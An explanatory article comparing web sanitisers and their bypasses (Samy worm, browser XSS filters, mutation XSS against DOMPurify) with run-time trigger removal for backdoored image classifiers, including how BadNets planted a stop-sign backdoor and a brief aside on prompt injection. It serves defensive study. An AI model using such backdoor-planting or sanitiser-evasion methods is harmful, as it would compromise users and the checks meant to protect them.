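# Web input sanitisation and its bypasses, compared with removing triggers from images given to backdoored vision models

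## What do a web sanitiser and a trigger-removal defence each try to do?

Input sanitisation alters data from an untrusted source before a program acts on it, so that nothing in the data can take control of the program. Web developers have used it for more than twenty years, mostly to stop visitors from planting code in web pages. Machine-learning researchers have since proposed a similar step for image classifiers that an attacker may have tampered with. Software alters each incoming image to try to destroy any secret signal in it before passing it to the classifier. Failures and fixes in web sanitisation have been publicly documented for years, while the evidence on image defences is more recent and comes from laboratory experiments.

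### A comment box

Suppose a recipe site copies visitors' comments into its pages, and a visitor types `I <b>love</b> this soup`. In HTML, the language of web pages, `<b>` and `</b>` mark the start and end of bold text. If the site inserts the comment unchanged, the browser treats these marks as instructions, and other visitors see "love" in bold without the brackets. This is harmless, but HTML also has markup that makes a browser run a program, so a visitor who can add bold text to the page may be able to run a script there in the same way.

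An attack of this kind is an injection attack, in which a program executes text supplied as data as if it were code or commands. When the code is a script that a victim's browser runs as part of a page the victim trusts, the attack is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. *Twenty-Two Years Since Revealing Cross-Site Scripting Attacks* (Hannousse, Yahiouche and Nait-Hamoud, 2022) dates the first report to late 1999, from security engineers at Microsoft. XSS has been on the top-ten list of the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for developers, from 2003 to at least the 2021 edition. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the same fault of treating data as instructions in SQL injection, where a visitor's text ends up inside a database command, and in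 buffer overflows.

Filtering, the crudest remedy, searches the input for known dangerous strings and either deletes them or rejects the whole input. A filter that deleted the word "script" would also delete it from a comment about a film script. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* says firewalls that match known attack strings are unreliable because people keep finding ways round them.

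Escaping keeps the content but changes how the receiving program reads it. The site replaces each special character with a code, such as `&lt;` for `<`, which browsers display as a visible bracket. Readers of the recipe site then see the comment exactly as the visitor typed it. In a blog post on web security, Justin Collins describes escaping as a reversible transformation, so the original text can be recovered. But the correct code depends on where the text will be placed. SEI, a software engineering institute at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in its coding guidance that an HTML attribute, a style sheet, a web address and a script each need a different escaping routine.

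Some sites, though, let visitors format their comments, and escaping would protect the page but disable the formatting. Such a site needs a sanitiser, a program that removes dangerous markup, such as scripts, and keeps the rest, including bold tags. The removed content can't be recovered, and Collins would use a sanitiser only where escaping is impossible. OWASP recommends sanitising in the same cases, but warns that changing the text afterwards can easily undo the protection. Sanitising is harder than escaping because the sanitiser has to predict what each piece of markup will do in a browser. If the sanitiser and the browser parse the text's structure differently (a parser differential), the prediction may be wrong.

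### A sticker on a stop sign

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a grid of pixel values, with no markup to strip, and returns a label. Training determines its behaviour by adjusting the network's numerical weights until its labels match those in a large set of examples. Anyone who controls the examples or the weights can add other behaviour.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how to plant a backdoor in an image classifier, and research on image backdoors starts from it. Its best-known experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied some of the photographs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs in the copies, and labelled those signs as speed-limit signs. A network trained on the originals and the altered copies classified 90.3%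 of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

This model is backdoored, meaning it behaves normally except when its input carries a trigger, here the yellow square. The model is dangerous because the gap between 89.3% and 90.0% is so small. A customer who tests it on a private set of photographs will find nothing wrong, because none of them has the yellow square.

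Gu and colleagues considered two ways for such a model to reach a victim, who might pay an outside party to do the training or download a ready-made model and adapt it to a new task. To test the second route, they retrained their US network on Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, whereas the accuracy of a network without the backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, later found that poisoning even 1% of the training images could send every triggered image to the attacker's class. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, add malicious training code and direct edits to a model's weights as other ways to introduce a backdoor.

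Triggers have become more varied too, and the differences matter a great deal for anyone who hopes to remove them:

- A patch is a small visible mark, such as the yellow square, on one part of the image.
- A blended pattern is a faint texture or second picture mixed into the whole image.
- Warping adds no mark at all and instead bends the image very slightly.
- An input-specific pattern changes from one image to the next, so a defender who has isolated one example does not have the others.
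- A real-world object is something a person can wear or place in front of a camera, such as the flag badges and facial tattoo that Doan and colleagues tested (they pasted theirs in digitally).

A trigger-removal defence alters each image at run time to disable any trigger before the protected model, which may contain a backdoor, classifies it. Doan and colleagues point out that discarding suspicious images is often not an option, because a self-driving car approaching a sign has to decide something. Many users cannot repair the model either, because they reach it only through an online service and can neither inspect nor retrain it. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender in that position who also does not know which images carry a trigger, so its defence cleans all of them.

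### The form they share

In both cases, an input x goes through a cleaner S, and an interpreter M acts on the result, so the user gets M(S(x)). On the recipe site, x is a comment, S is the sanitiser, M is the browser, and M(S(x)) is the page on the screen and anything that runs in it. In the vision case, x is an image, S is the trigger-removal defence, M is the protected model, and M(S(x)) is a label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) write their defence in this form in *Beyond Small Patches*, with the protected classifier making its final prediction from the purified image.

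S has two conditions to meet:

- Safety: whatever x the attacker supplies, M(S(x)) never does what the attacker wants.
- Fidelity: for every benign x, M(S(x)) agrees with M(x).

A sanitiser can easily meet either requirement alone. It would be perfectly safe if it replaced every comment with a blank, and perfectly faithful if it changed nothing. Meeting both with a single S is hard because S cannot reliably distinguish hostile inputs from harmless ones.

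Neither condition covers the useful part of a hostile input. If a comment contains both a script and a good tip about stock, the site's owner would want to keep the tip. Keeping the useful part matters more for the car, because removing the trigger helps little if the model then mistakes the stop sign for a bend warning instead of a speed limit. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy therefore count a purification as successful only when the model returns the true class.

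Researchers therefore evaluate trigger removal with three measures, which Yu and colleagues define using the backdoored model's answers after cleaning. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the attacker's class. Recovered accuracy, which Yu and colleagues call poison accuracy, is the share of triggered images that it classifies correctly.

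Suppose a defence cleans 1,000 triggered images, none of which belongs to the attacker's class. The model then puts 20 in the attacker's class, 750 in the right class and 230 in other wrong classes. The attack success rate (ASR) is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%, and the recovered accuracy is 75%. Measuring clean accuracy requires a separate batch of images without triggers. If the model classifies 900 out of 1,000 of those correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%.

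The 230 images are easy to overlook because the ASR does not count them. The ASR is only 2%, but the model is still wrong about a quarter of the triggered images. The gap can be much larger in real results. Yu and colleagues tested an earlier defence, DataElixir, against a patch trigger on German traffic signs, and measured a clean accuracy of 94.38%, an ASR of 2.49% and a recovered accuracy of 41.73%. The model therefore put more than half of the triggered signs in a wrong class other than the attacker's, which clean accuracy and ASR do not measure.

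The measures also only approximate safety and fidelity. ASR is an average over the triggers someone has tried, whereas safety concerns every input an attacker might supply. Clean accuracy compares the model's answer with the correct label, whereas fidelity compares it with M(x). A cleaner that corrected a mistake the model makes on a clean image would therefore raise clean accuracy but violate fidelity.

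Yu and colleagues seem to use slightly different sets of images for their figures before and after cleaning. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equal classes, they report an ASR of 100% and a recovered accuracy of 10% for most attacks with no defence. These add up to more than 100%, presumably because a tenth of the images already belonged to the attacker's class and counted towards both figures. With a defence, one result pairs a recovered accuracy of 90.76% with an ASR of 0.11%, which is arithmetically impossible if those images are still counted. The effect is small compared with a fall in ASR from 100% to 1%, but it could matter when two defences differ by about a point.

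### Who has compared them before

Doan and colleagues come close to drawing this comparison, though the main text of their paper, *Februus*, mentions no web sanitiser. They open by asking whether "classical notions of input sanitization" can work on the visual inputs of a neural network, and they believe they were the first to try this against Trojans, another name for backdoors. Their defence finds a suspicious region of the image and paints over it. It cut the ASR from 100% to 0.25% or less on four datasets, so they answer yes. That is good evidence about the triggers they tested, but it doesn't show whether the failures of web sanitisers will recur with images.

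Sharing the word "sanitisation" does not show that the two defences are alike, and the word has several meanings in backdoor research. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a platform for evaluating backdoors, uses "model sanitization" for repairing the network and "input reformation" for cleaning inputs. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), "dataset sanitization" means removing or repairing suspicious training examples before training starts. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, has a category called "test data sanitization" that does operate at run time, but it includes methods that only detect bad inputs as well as methods that clean them.

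For language models, where the hostile input is text, the comparison is more explicit and more disputed. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a tool that removes malicious instructions from long prompts, inspired by the cleaning of web input against SQL injection, but concedes that a prompt has no clear separation between instruction and data. David C considers the comparison dangerous for that reason. A developer can make a database engine keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token, so a defence that works for the database may have no equivalent. By contrast, according to *CBCL* (2026), von Hippel and Miyazono, also discussing language models, argue that AI security is fundamentally a problem of language-theoretic security. This school of thought blames many exploitable errors on a mismatch between the complexity of an input language and the parser that has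 to recognise it.

The clearest precedent for images is a short passage in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* by Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), who had attacked deployed machine-learning systems with full access to them. They compared stripping characters from web forms, to prevent SQL injection, with the problem of stickers that mislead a vision model, and wanted both handled as input sanitisation. Their stickers were adversarial examples, which exploit the mistakes of an honestly trained model, but the obstacles they describe also apply to backdoors. They found that methods for keeping invalid inputs away from a model were less robust and more improvised than the models themselves, partly because for many systems nobody can say what a valid input is. For instance, standard labelled image datasets do not distinguish a printed picture of a road sign from a real one.

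Evtimov and colleagues also expected a sanitiser that is itself a trained model to have its own blind spots. They left open whether a single input could fool both the sanitiser and the model behind it. For a backdoored model, the question is whether a trigger can pass through S and still activate the hidden behaviour in M.

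## Why did filtering and escaping keep failing in web applications?

### Magic quotes

PHP, a programming language for websites, used to escape visitors' input automatically. When a feature called magic quotes was on, PHP put a backslash before every quotation mark a visitor sent. In a database command, a quotation mark can end a piece of text, so the database reads whatever follows as part of the command. The backslash makes the database treat the mark as ordinary text. According to the PHP manual, the feature was meant to prevent SQL injection, and it helped a few beginners write safer code without knowing it.

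But PHP added the backslashes as soon as the input arrived, before the program had decided where to send the text, so it applied S without knowing M. If the recipe site emailed a comment to its owner instead of storing it, the owner would read `It\'s lovely soup`. According to thePHP.cc, a program had to undo PHP's escaping before it could escape the text correctly for its actual destination. It also had to check whether there was anything to undo, because some servers had the feature on and others had it off. The PHP manual notes that the sample settings turned magic quotes on for development and off for live sites. A program that relied on the backslashes could therefore pass all its tests in development and then run unprotected on a live site.

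PHP's developers agreed in a *Request for Comments* that magic quotes was "not the best solution to any problem", though many people still used it. They marked it for removal in version 5.3 (2009) and removed it in version 5.4 (2012). By then web developers had better options, such as database-specific escaping routines and prepared statements, which keep data out of the command.

### The Samy worm

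In 2005 MySpace was the world's most popular social network, with more than 32 million users. Its profile filter deleted the word "javascript", which members needed to run code there. On 4 October a member called Samy got a script past the filter by splitting the word over two lines, as *How to get 1 million MySpace friends* explains. The filter found no match, but Internet Explorer ignored the line break and ran the script. A blog post on ilia.ws (2005) describes the same trick.

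Any logged-in member who viewed Samy's profile unknowingly added him as a friend, and the script copied itself into that member's profile. Samy went from 73 friends to over a million within a day. For comparison, *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses* (Grossman, 2007) gives first-day totals of about 359,000 computers for the Code Red worm of 2001 and 336,000 for Blaster in 2003, though those worms took over whole computers, whereas Samy's only altered web profiles. MySpace had to shut the site down to stop the spread, fix the hole and clean up.

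*How to get 1 million MySpace friends* partly blames lax browsers. Grossman blames the site, whose lists of forbidden input were "far from perfect", and stresses that the attack required no flaw in the victims' own computers. Both are partly right, because the hole was a parser differential. The filter looked for a particular string of letters, as MySpace had designed it to, but Internet Explorer also accepted variants of that string as the same word.

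### Filters inside the browser

Browser makers also tried to protect visitors to vulnerable sites. Microsoft built an XSS filter into Internet Explorer 8 in 2008, and Google added a similar one, the XSS Auditor, to Chrome in 2010. Both targeted reflected XSS, in which an attacker hides a script in a link and the site copies it into the page it sends back. Since the browser handles both the link and the page, it can look for anything resembling a script that appears in both.

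*An Update on the Edge XSS Filter* (2018), a post on Microsoft manager Eric Lawrence's blog text/plain, describes the history of Microsoft's filter, which searched the raw text of each page. The search could take several seconds of processor time in the worst cases, and Microsoft had to keep updating the filter as researchers found ways round it. Chrome's filter ran after the browser had parsed the page, and checked only the parts that could execute code. According to The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor*, it added practically no overhead unless the request contained a single quote, a double quote or an angle bracket.

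That shortcut was a mistake because some pages leave out the quotation marks around attribute values, and an attack on such a page may need none of those characters. The Auditor did not check attacks without them at all. This was one of 17 flaws that Lekies, Stock and Johns reported in 2014 in *A tale of the weaknesses of current client-side XSS filtering*. They built a program to generate attacks that used the flaws, ran it against 1,602 real vulnerabilities on popular sites, and got past the Auditor in 75% of cases. But all of these vulnerabilities were in scripts running in the browser, and the Auditor was mainly meant to catch mistakes made on the server, so the 75% is a poor guide to how well it did its main job.

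The filters could also make a safe site unsafe. A filter could detect that a script was in both the link and the page, but not whether the site had copied it from the link into the page. Braun's *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* describes how an attacker could exploit this by adding a copy of one of the site's own scripts to a link. The filter would treat the genuine script as injected and disable it. If that script was a security library, the rest of the page would run without it.

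From version 57, Chrome avoided this by blocking the whole page, but blocking leaked information. An attacker could load someone else's page in a frame, with a guess at its contents in the address, and tell whether the guess was right by whether the browser blocked the page. text/plain describes this leak as a weakness of even the best filters. Chrome later went back to disabling individual scripts, which prompted Braun's complaint.

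Microsoft was the first to remove its filter. A large rewrite of the Edge browser, released in April 2018, accidentally reversed one of the filter's checks, so it inspected navigation within a site and ignored navigation from other sites. Many bug reports followed. While working through them, the engineers concluded that the filter had long been more trouble than it was worth, and they removed it in that October's update instead of repairing it.

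Google security engineer Eduardo Vela Nava and his colleagues reviewed every internal XSS bug that had triggered Chrome's XSS Auditor in the previous three months and found a way past the Auditor for all of them, according to a statement quoted by Sophos. Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, announced the Auditor's removal that July. The short list of reasons began with "Bypasses abound" and included "Once detected, there's nothing good to do." Chrome's developers switched the Auditor off in August 2019 and removed it for version 78. Apple kept it in WebKit, Safari's engine, for two more years, until Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, called its benefit "small (perhaps nonexistent)". Firefox never shipped such a filter.

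### Why the cleaning fails

A list of forbidden strings covers only what its author thought of. *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild* (Klein, Barber and colleagues, 2022), a study of popular websites, gives two examples. One site removed script, link and image tags but did not remove many other tags that can run code, including an obsolete spelling of the image tag that browsers still accept. Another site's code targeted the snippet that security testers commonly use to demonstrate a hole, so it would have passed a quick test but failed to stop an attack written differently.

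Even a complete list would go out of date, because HTML keeps gaining new elements. Attackers can also test an attack privately until it works, but when browsers had filters, a fix had to wait for the next release. According to text/plain, that took six weeks for Chrome and several months for Internet Explorer.

Deleting text causes its own problems because it joins the text on either side. Suppose a filter deletes every "spam" it finds in a single pass. Given `spspamam`, it deletes the middle four letters and leaves "spam". Klein and colleagues found sanitisers with this fault, and one that ran its two steps in the wrong order. The first step removed script tags and the second removed all other tags, so the second could create a new script tag after the check for them had finished. Programmers also misunderstand JavaScript's standard replace function, which by default changes only the first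 match. Repeating a deletion until nothing matches fixes the "spam" problem, but the filter still misses strings that aren't on its list.

Escaping deletes nothing, yet it can still fail if the programmer has the wrong destination in mind. Suppose the recipe site credits each photograph in an attribute, as in `<img src="soup.jpg" alt="Photo by Ann">`, and it escapes angle brackets but not quotation marks. In ordinary page text that would be enough to stop a visitor adding a tag. In the attribute, a visitor who gives her name as `Ann" title="Chef` ends the `alt` text early and adds a second attribute:

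`<img src="soup.jpg" alt="Photo by Ann" title="Chef">`

If a page puts user input in an HTML title attribute, an attacker who can close the quotes around it can add another attribute that runs a script. Escaping double quotes prevents this only if the template uses double quotes around the value. JavaScript's built-in function for encoding web addresses has the same gap, since it encodes double quotes but not single quotes. Text inserted into a script is even harder to protect, because many more characters have a special meaning there.

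### A survey of 20,000 websites

Klein and colleagues wanted to know how common these mistakes are. Earlier researchers had mostly examined a handful of programs. Some tested each sanitiser against a collection of known attacks, which can only find mistakes that someone has already made elsewhere. Klein and colleagues instead worked out what each sanitiser could let through. They looked only at JavaScript that runs in the visitor's browser, where programmers had no standard sanitiser and often wrote their own.

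In April and May 2021, researchers visited the 20,000 most popular websites with a modified Firefox. The browser marked every character that came from a page's address, which an attacker can control by sending someone a link. It then recorded each operation on those characters until they reached a point where the browser might execute them. If some of the operations removed or escaped dangerous characters, the researchers treated that code as a sanitiser.

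Next they calculated the set of all strings the sanitiser could output, and checked whether any contained an attack that would work at that spot in the page. For example, a sanitiser that deletes only the first double quote is insecure in a double-quoted attribute, because its output can still contain double quotes. The program then worked backwards to find an input that would produce the attack, in this case one with an extra double quote at the front for the sanitiser to delete. Finally, the researchers tried such inputs on the live pages, with a harmless logging function in place of a real attack.

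They found relevant data flows on 3,787 domains. (Klein and colleagues give 3,887 in the slides of a later talk, but only the lower figure fits the rest of their numbers.) On 2,372 of these domains they found no sanitiser, and they describe the flows there as directly exploitable. The other 1,415 domains used 817 different sanitisers, of which the program could analyse 705. It classified 88 of these (12.5%) as insecure where they were used. The researchers could no longer test ten of the 88 because the page or the data flow had gone. They bypassed 40 of the remaining 78 and ran code, which is 51.3% of those they could test and about 6% of the 705 analysed.

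Both percentages only approximate the share of sanitisers that an attacker could beat in practice. Many of the 38 failed attempts failed because other code on the page happened to cut off or break the attack, which isn't reliable protection. On the other hand, some of the successful attacks would fail in modern browsers, which automatically encode web addresses. The researchers switched this encoding off because older browsers such as Internet Explorer lack it and a site shouldn't depend on it. A verdict of "secure" also covers only the attack strings that the program looked for.

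The affected sites included banks, retailers and news organisations, and a site's popularity made little difference to whether its sanitiser was secure. Who wrote the sanitiser seems to have mattered more. Among domains using a sanitiser hosted on their own site, 9.9% had an insecure one, compared with 4.7% of domains using somebody else's.

Klein and colleagues also compared the sanitisers with OWASP's advice on which characters to escape in each place:

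| Where the text goes | What OWASP would escape | Sanitisers found | Share following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page text | Angle brackets, quotation marks and ampersands | 169 | 46.2% |
| Attribute | Nearly everything except letters and digits | 480 | 18.1% |
| Script | Nearly everything except letters and digits | 55 | 7.3% |

OWASP's advice is deliberately strict, so a sanitiser that falls short of it may still be safe where it is currently used. This is why so few sanitisers follow the advice, yet only one in eight is insecure. But a programmer who copies such a sanitiser to another page, or changes the quotation marks around its output, may create a vulnerability without changing the sanitiser itself.

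### What filtering was good for

Filtering and escaping still did some good. In the survey, far more domains had no sanitiser on their exploitable flows than had a broken one (2,372 against 102). Even a mediocre filter stops people who paste in a well-known attack and give up when it doesn't work, and it needs very little money or computing time. Lekies and colleagues quote David Ross, who created Microsoft's browser filter, as saying that it defended against the most common attacks but would never be "an XSS panacea". Chrome's developers knew of several bypasses when they launched the Auditor, and Invicti's *Goodbye XSS Auditor* quotes their judgement that it did enough good to be on by default anyway.

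Vela Nava later said that his team had no evidence of the Auditor stopping any XSS. His survey is strong evidence about skilled attackers, since Google's own security staff found the bypasses. It is much weaker evidence about lazy attackers, because nobody counted the crude attacks that failed and were never reported. His other objection applies even to a partly effective filter. Developers whose bugs set off the Auditor saw the browser report that it had stopped the attack, and his team struggled to persuade them to fix the bugs.

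The case for escaping is much stronger, provided the programmer knows where the text will go. Klein and colleagues conclude that encoding the right characters for the context is secure, and that it works because it doesn't involve parsing the input. Google's Closure library takes this approach. Escaping can occasionally break something, for instance when a server misinterprets a web address because part of it has been encoded. It also doesn't suit a site that lets visitors use bold tags.

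## How do attacks get past sanitisers that parse their input?

Many of the broken sanitisers in the survey of 20,000 websites treated a visitor's text as a string of characters without parsing its structure. Sanitisers with a real HTML parser are the natural remedy, but Klein and Johns (2024), in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, got attacks past nine of the eleven popular ones they tested.

### Parse, remove, write, parse again

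A parser turns markup into a tree. For example, `<p>I <b>love</b> this soup</p>` becomes a paragraph with three branches: the text "I", a bold element containing "love", and the text "this soup". The sanitiser walks through this tree, removes every element or attribute that its rules don't permit, and writes the tree back out as text. To display the page, the browser parses that text into a second tree, which the sanitiser hasn't inspected.

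Most of the time the two trees match. But a browser never rejects a badly written page. It repairs the page, and some repairs move things around. Suppose a visitor to the recipe site types this:

`<table><div>Soup of the day</div></table>`

A `div` is a general-purpose block, and HTML doesn't allow one directly inside a table. The browser therefore takes the block out and puts it in front of the table:

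`<div>Soup of the day</div><table></table>`

The HTML standard prescribes this repair. As Klein and Johns point out, a parser that reports each tag as soon as it reaches it can't comply, because it would have to retract tags it had already reported. Browser makers can't stop repairing pages, because badly formed pages are still common and many would break.

The position of characters in a page matters for security because the same characters can be text in one place and markup in another. A page title can only contain text, so a browser given `<title>My <b>best</b> soup</title>` shows the bold tags literally in the tab. Style sheets and text boxes have similar rules. Embedded drawings and mathematical formulas follow rules of their own. A style element contains only text in ordinary HTML, but inside a drawing it can contain other elements. The `noscript` element contains text if the browser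 has scripts switched on and markup if they are off.

An attacker can use HTML's parsing rules to write input containing a dangerous passage that the sanitiser parses as text, and so leaves in place because text can't run. If the browser then builds a different tree, in which the passage sits somewhere that allows markup, the passage becomes a live element. Forbidding more tags wouldn't help, because the sanitiser didn't parse any part of the passage as a tag.

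Some attacks exploit a parser differential, in which the sanitiser and the browser parse the same markup differently. But a mutation attack doesn't always need two different parsers, because a single browser can parse some markup, write the tree out, parse the result and end up with a different tree. The HTML standard includes a warning in its instructions for writing trees out that parsing the output may "not return the original tree structure".

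### Disagreements outside HTML

Programs interpreted the same input differently long before anyone studied the problem in sanitisers. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, describes a flaw, announced in 2000, in a web shop program. The program checked that a file's name ended in "html" before opening it. An attacker could put a zero byte in the middle of a name. The check treated the byte as an ordinary character, but the function that opened the file treated it as the end of the name, and so opened a different, forbidden file.

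Android phones had a similar fault in the code that installs apps. One parser verified an app's contents and another extracted them, but the verifier could interpret a large length as a negative number and read from the wrong place. An attacker could then make the phone verify harmless bytes but install malicious ones.

Escaping and sanitising also assume that all programs divide bytes into characters the same way. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, a character takes up one to four bytes, and the first byte indicates how many. In 2022 a researcher found that two parsers in the Zoom chat system handled invalid sequences differently. When the first byte indicated a three-byte character but the next two bytes didn't fit, one parser read all three as a single character and the other read three separate characters. If one of those bytes was part of a tag, only the second parser detected the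 tag. An attacker could therefore send text that Zoom's server read as one message and the recipient's program read as two. Ali and Smith trace the flaw to a missing validity check, which let both parsers accept input they should have rejected.

### Browsers that rewrote harmless markup

In 2006 a user reported an apparently minor fault in a browser's print preview. The following year a researcher named Hasegawa showed that the browser was rewriting the page's markup in a way that could turn a harmless attribute into a script. *mXSS Attacks* (Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues, 2013) showed that this was the first of at least seven kinds of such flaw, and named the class mutation-based XSS.

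The cause was a shortcut called innerHTML, which lets a script read part of a page as text or replace it with new text. Browsers tidied the markup on the way through, partly to save processing time. Internet Explorer 8, for example, would take this:

`<s class="">hello&#x20;<b>goodbye</b>`

and turn it into this:

`<S>hello <B>goodbye</B></S>`

The browser dropped the empty attribute, closed the open tag and replaced the code `&#x20;` with the space it stands for. These changes are harmless here. In other cases, browsers replaced an escaped quotation mark with a real one, which ended the quoted text early and caused the rest to be treated as markup. One kind of rewriting removed a layer of escaping each time it ran, so escaping twice only delayed the problem.

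Webmail services were the most affected. A service would filter an incoming message and display it safely, but when the reader clicked "Reply", it typically used innerHTML to copy the message into the editing box, and the copy could contain a working script. Heiderich and colleagues planted such attacks in Yahoo! Mail and several other services. All the sanitisers they analysed were vulnerable at the time, even though the markup was harmless when it was checked. Stricter rules would have been a poor fix because they would have blocked markup that many legitimate pages use. The researchers worked mainly on getting browsers changed, and several of their reports led to changes.

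### DOMPurify

DOMPurify, a widely used sanitiser, normally runs in the visitor's browser and uses the browser's own parser. This removes the most obvious reason the sanitiser and the browser might interpret the same input differently. DOMPurify had about 399 million downloads when Klein and Johns counted.

*Pentest-Report DOMPurify 02.2015* (filedescriptor, 2015) describes an early three-day audit of DOMPurify that found no direct bypass on modern browsers. It found five issues, three of them minor. The critical one was a mutation in Internet Explorer 9, which copied part of an attribute into the page without proper quotation marks. DOMPurify's developers thought it unfeasible to work around that kind of browser bug and stopped supporting the browser. The other serious issue let an attacker make DOMPurify misidentify a modern browser as obsolete and return its input uncleaned, but only if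 the site had turned off a protection that was on by default.

*Mutation XSS via namespace confusion* (Bentkowski, 2020) describes a bypass of the sanitiser DOMPurify that relied on no browser bug. HTML forbids a form inside another form, but badly nested tags can make a standard-compliant parser create one anyway. DOMPurify wrote that tree out as well-nested markup with one form inside the other. When the browser parsed this markup, it applied the rule and dropped the inner form. That left a later element one level higher in the tree, directly inside a mathematical formula, where different parsing rules apply. A style block that had contained only text now contained markup, including an image tag that ran a script.

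Every step followed the standard, and the same browser did the parsing both times. Bentkowski concluded that writing a cleaned tree out as text and parsing it again was "prone to mutation XSS-es by design", and that more bypasses were only a matter of time. He advised sites to have DOMPurify hand over the tree itself and skip the second parse. (The browser Sanitizer API also avoids going from text to text.)

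DOMPurify's patch looked for possible mutations inside text but didn't check HTML comments. PortSwigger's *Bypassing DOMPurify again with mutation XSS* describes how its author soon used a comment to get round the patch. DOMPurify fixed that in version 2.1. In December 2020, Bentkowski's *Helping secure DOMPurify* explained a change he had contributed, which he hoped would "kill an entire class of bypasses". But Heiderich (2021), in *mXSS in 2021*, set out to explain why mutation attacks in general would continue to be a problem.

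In March 2026 OSV's *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, described an attack its finders call re-contextualisation, in which the website itself causes the browser to read the input differently from the sanitiser. The website cleans a comment, wraps the result in another element and gives the combination to the browser. Suppose the comment contains an image whose written description includes the wrapper's closing tag. The sanitiser, DOMPurify, keeps the description because it is only text. But inside certain wrappers the browser ignores all markup until it reaches the closing tag, so it takes the one in the description as the end of the wrapper and treats the rest of the description as part of the page.

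The people who found the flaw tried ten wrappers, and six were vulnerable. Fluid Attacks' *DOMPurify mXSS via Re-Contextualization* lists versions 3.1.3 to 3.3.1 as affected, with a fix in 3.3.2, and rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10. OSV rates it 6.9, also a medium score, and lists every version before 3.3.2 as affected. It is debatable whether DOMPurify was at fault, because it handled the comment correctly for the expected insertion point and had no information about the wrapper. The advisory recommends sanitising as close as possible to the point of insertion and leaving the result unchanged afterwards.

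### Twelve million fragments

Experts found all of these bypasses by studying one sanitiser closely. Klein and Johns automated the search to learn how common such flaws were. They looked at sanitisers that run on a website's server, where the browser's parser isn't available and the sanitiser has to use a different one. In the slides for a talk also called *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, Klein recalls that the earlier survey led him to recommend sanitisers with real parsers, and asks whether that helps.

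The researchers searched the HTML standard and found 47 elements with awkward parsing rules. They then wrote a program, MutaGen, to generate HTML fragments that are hard to parse. Each fragment began with one of three well-known ways to run a script, which any sanitiser ought to catch. MutaGen then added up to 25 random layers, for instance by putting an opening tag in front, enclosing everything so far in an attribute, or encoding the special characters. It produced 12 million different fragments.

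The eleven sanitisers were written for JavaScript, Java, PHP, Ruby and .NET. Each one cleaned every fragment, first with its default settings and then, where possible, with permissive settings that allowed all the tags MutaGen used. The researchers loaded any suspicious output into Chromium, Firefox and WebKit, and a harmless reporting function recorded whether a script ran. The whole run took two weeks on one server.

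They also measured how closely each sanitiser's tree matched the browser's. They listed the path to every endpoint in both trees, such as "first image in first block", and divided the number of paths the trees shared by the number of distinct paths across both. If each tree has three endpoints and two of them match, there are four distinct paths and the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Identical trees score 1.

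| Sanitiser | Language | Similarity to Chromium | Fragments that ran, default settings | Fragments that ran, permissive settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | Ruby | 0.94 | 0 | 2,178 |
| HtmlSanitizer | .NET | 0.90 | 0 | 966 |
| DOMPurify with jsdom 19 | JavaScript | 0.88 | 31 | 154 |
| DOMPurify with jsdom 22 | JavaScript | 0.87 | 0 | 341 |
| AntiSamy | Java | 0.58 | 7 | 2,116 |
| Typo3 html-sanitizer | PHP | 0.52 | 4,754 | 52,214 |
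| JSoup | Java | 0.51 | 0 | 13,265 |
| google-caja-sanitizer | JavaScript | 0.50 | 5,354 | Not adjustable |
| sanitize-html | JavaScript | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| sanitizer | JavaScript | 0.36 | 4,971 | Not adjustable |
| loofah | Ruby | 0.22 | 0 | Not adjustable |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | .NET | 0.15 | 5,080 | 34,384 |

(DOMPurify appears twice because the researchers tested it with two versions of jsdom, the separate parser it needs on a server.)

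Six of the eleven sanitisers let attacks through with their default settings, and three more did so only with permissive settings. Klein and Johns think the permissive results still matter, because sites often adjust the defaults and most of the bypasses needed only one or two extra tags. They catalogued 16 separate bypasses in seven sanitisers, and didn't itemise those in the two built on Caja, an abandoned Google project. The numbers in the table are much larger because thousands of fragments can exploit the same flaw. They are a poor measure of how hard a sanitiser is to bypass, since an attacker needs only one fragment that works.

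Even inside sanitisers, the old remedy of escaping mattered more than accurate parsing. The two sanitisers that nobody bypassed, sanitize-html and loofah, scored only 0.39 and 0.22 for similarity, whereas rgrove/sanitize scored 0.94 and still failed with permissive settings. Bad parsing was no protection either, since HtmlRuleSanitizer parsed badly and was bypassed. Unlike the others, sanitize-html and loofah consistently escaped whatever they had parsed as text when they wrote it back out. If the browser then parsed that text as markup, it found only encoded brackets. According to Klein and Johns, the same practice would have prevented 14 of the 16 bypasses.

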